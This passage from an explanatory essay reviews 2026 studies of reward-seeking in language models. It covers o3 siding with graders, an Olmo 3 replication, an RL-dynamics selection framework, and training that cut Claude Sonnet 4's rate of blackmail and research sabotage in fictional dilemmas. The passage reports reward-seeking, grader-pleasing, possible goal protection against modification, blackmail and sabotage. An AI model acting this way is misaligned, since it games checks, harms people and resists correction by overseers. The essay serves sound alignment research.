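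This is unusually good evidence about change because it follows one model as it becomes more capable. But the same training also gave the model more experience with graders, and either the capability or the experience could have changed its behavior. The test also doesn't show whether pleasing the grader is a final preference. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that a model might want the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal from modification.

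The result may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training on tasks with checkable answers. Olmo was no more inclined to side with the grader after that training than before it. Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in amount or kind, but this sort of training doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

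Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework for measuring which traits reinforcement learning makes more common. The basic idea resembles natural selection. Suppose half of a model's attempts include reasoning about the grader, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. If training reproduced attempts in proportion to their success rate, the share that include this reasoning would rise from 50% to 60% in one round. A trait that does nothing useful would also spread if it happened to appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones.

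*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this idea on features of a model's internal activity while the model learned to solve math problems. Whether a feature initially correlated with reward helped predict whether it would become more or less common, but the size and path of the change varied between features.

Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments. Suppose training consists of 1,000 attempts. If they are all at one task, a trick that works only on that task can be rewarded up to 1,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each such trick can be rewarded at most 10 times, while a strategy that works everywhere can still be rewarded 1,000 times. Working out what the grader will reward is one such general strategy. In the toy model in *Physics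 of RL*, enough variety similarly lets reward-seeking take over even if it starts out very rare. But doing what the user asks could also succeed on most tasks, so variety alone doesn't determine which general strategy training favors.

If the prediction is right, the varied training that makes models widely useful could also make them seek reward. Capability and reward-seeking would then rise together even if neither caused the other.

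### Was it the intelligence or the training?

If the food buyer became smarter by taking a course written by an egg company, and then preferred eggs, we couldn't tell whether the preference came from its greater intelligence or from the course's content. Most comparisons between language models have this problem. One way around it is to train copies of the same model differently, without trying to make them more capable, and see whether their values differ.

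*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas that tempted it to do things like blackmail someone or sabotage research, and it misbehaved in 22% of them. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more such examples it fell to about 1%.

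A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users on their own dilemmas, worked equally well. It also produced the best behavior on a broader assessment, whereas training on examples close to the test improved behavior less in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which developers had trained on such examples, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

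Differences in training can therefore change a model's values a great deal without comparably changing its intelligence. A model that behaves well only in situations like its training examples may have learned what to do in those situations without acquiring a new final preference. How far new values carry over also depends on the character the model is playing. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

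The opposite experiment would make a model more intelligent without changing its training. Switching on a reasoning mode comes close, because the same model thinks for longer. In Menon and colleagues' tests, reasoning made Sonnet 4.5 much better at adopting a new goal when its instructions changed. But when Sonnet took over from GPT-4o mini after a temporary change of goal, reasoning didn't make it more reliable at returning to the main goal. The researchers assigned these goals, so the tests show how well a model follows instructions more than what it wants for its own sake. A closer test would measure a model's final preferences, give it new facts and more time to reflect, and then measure those preferences again.
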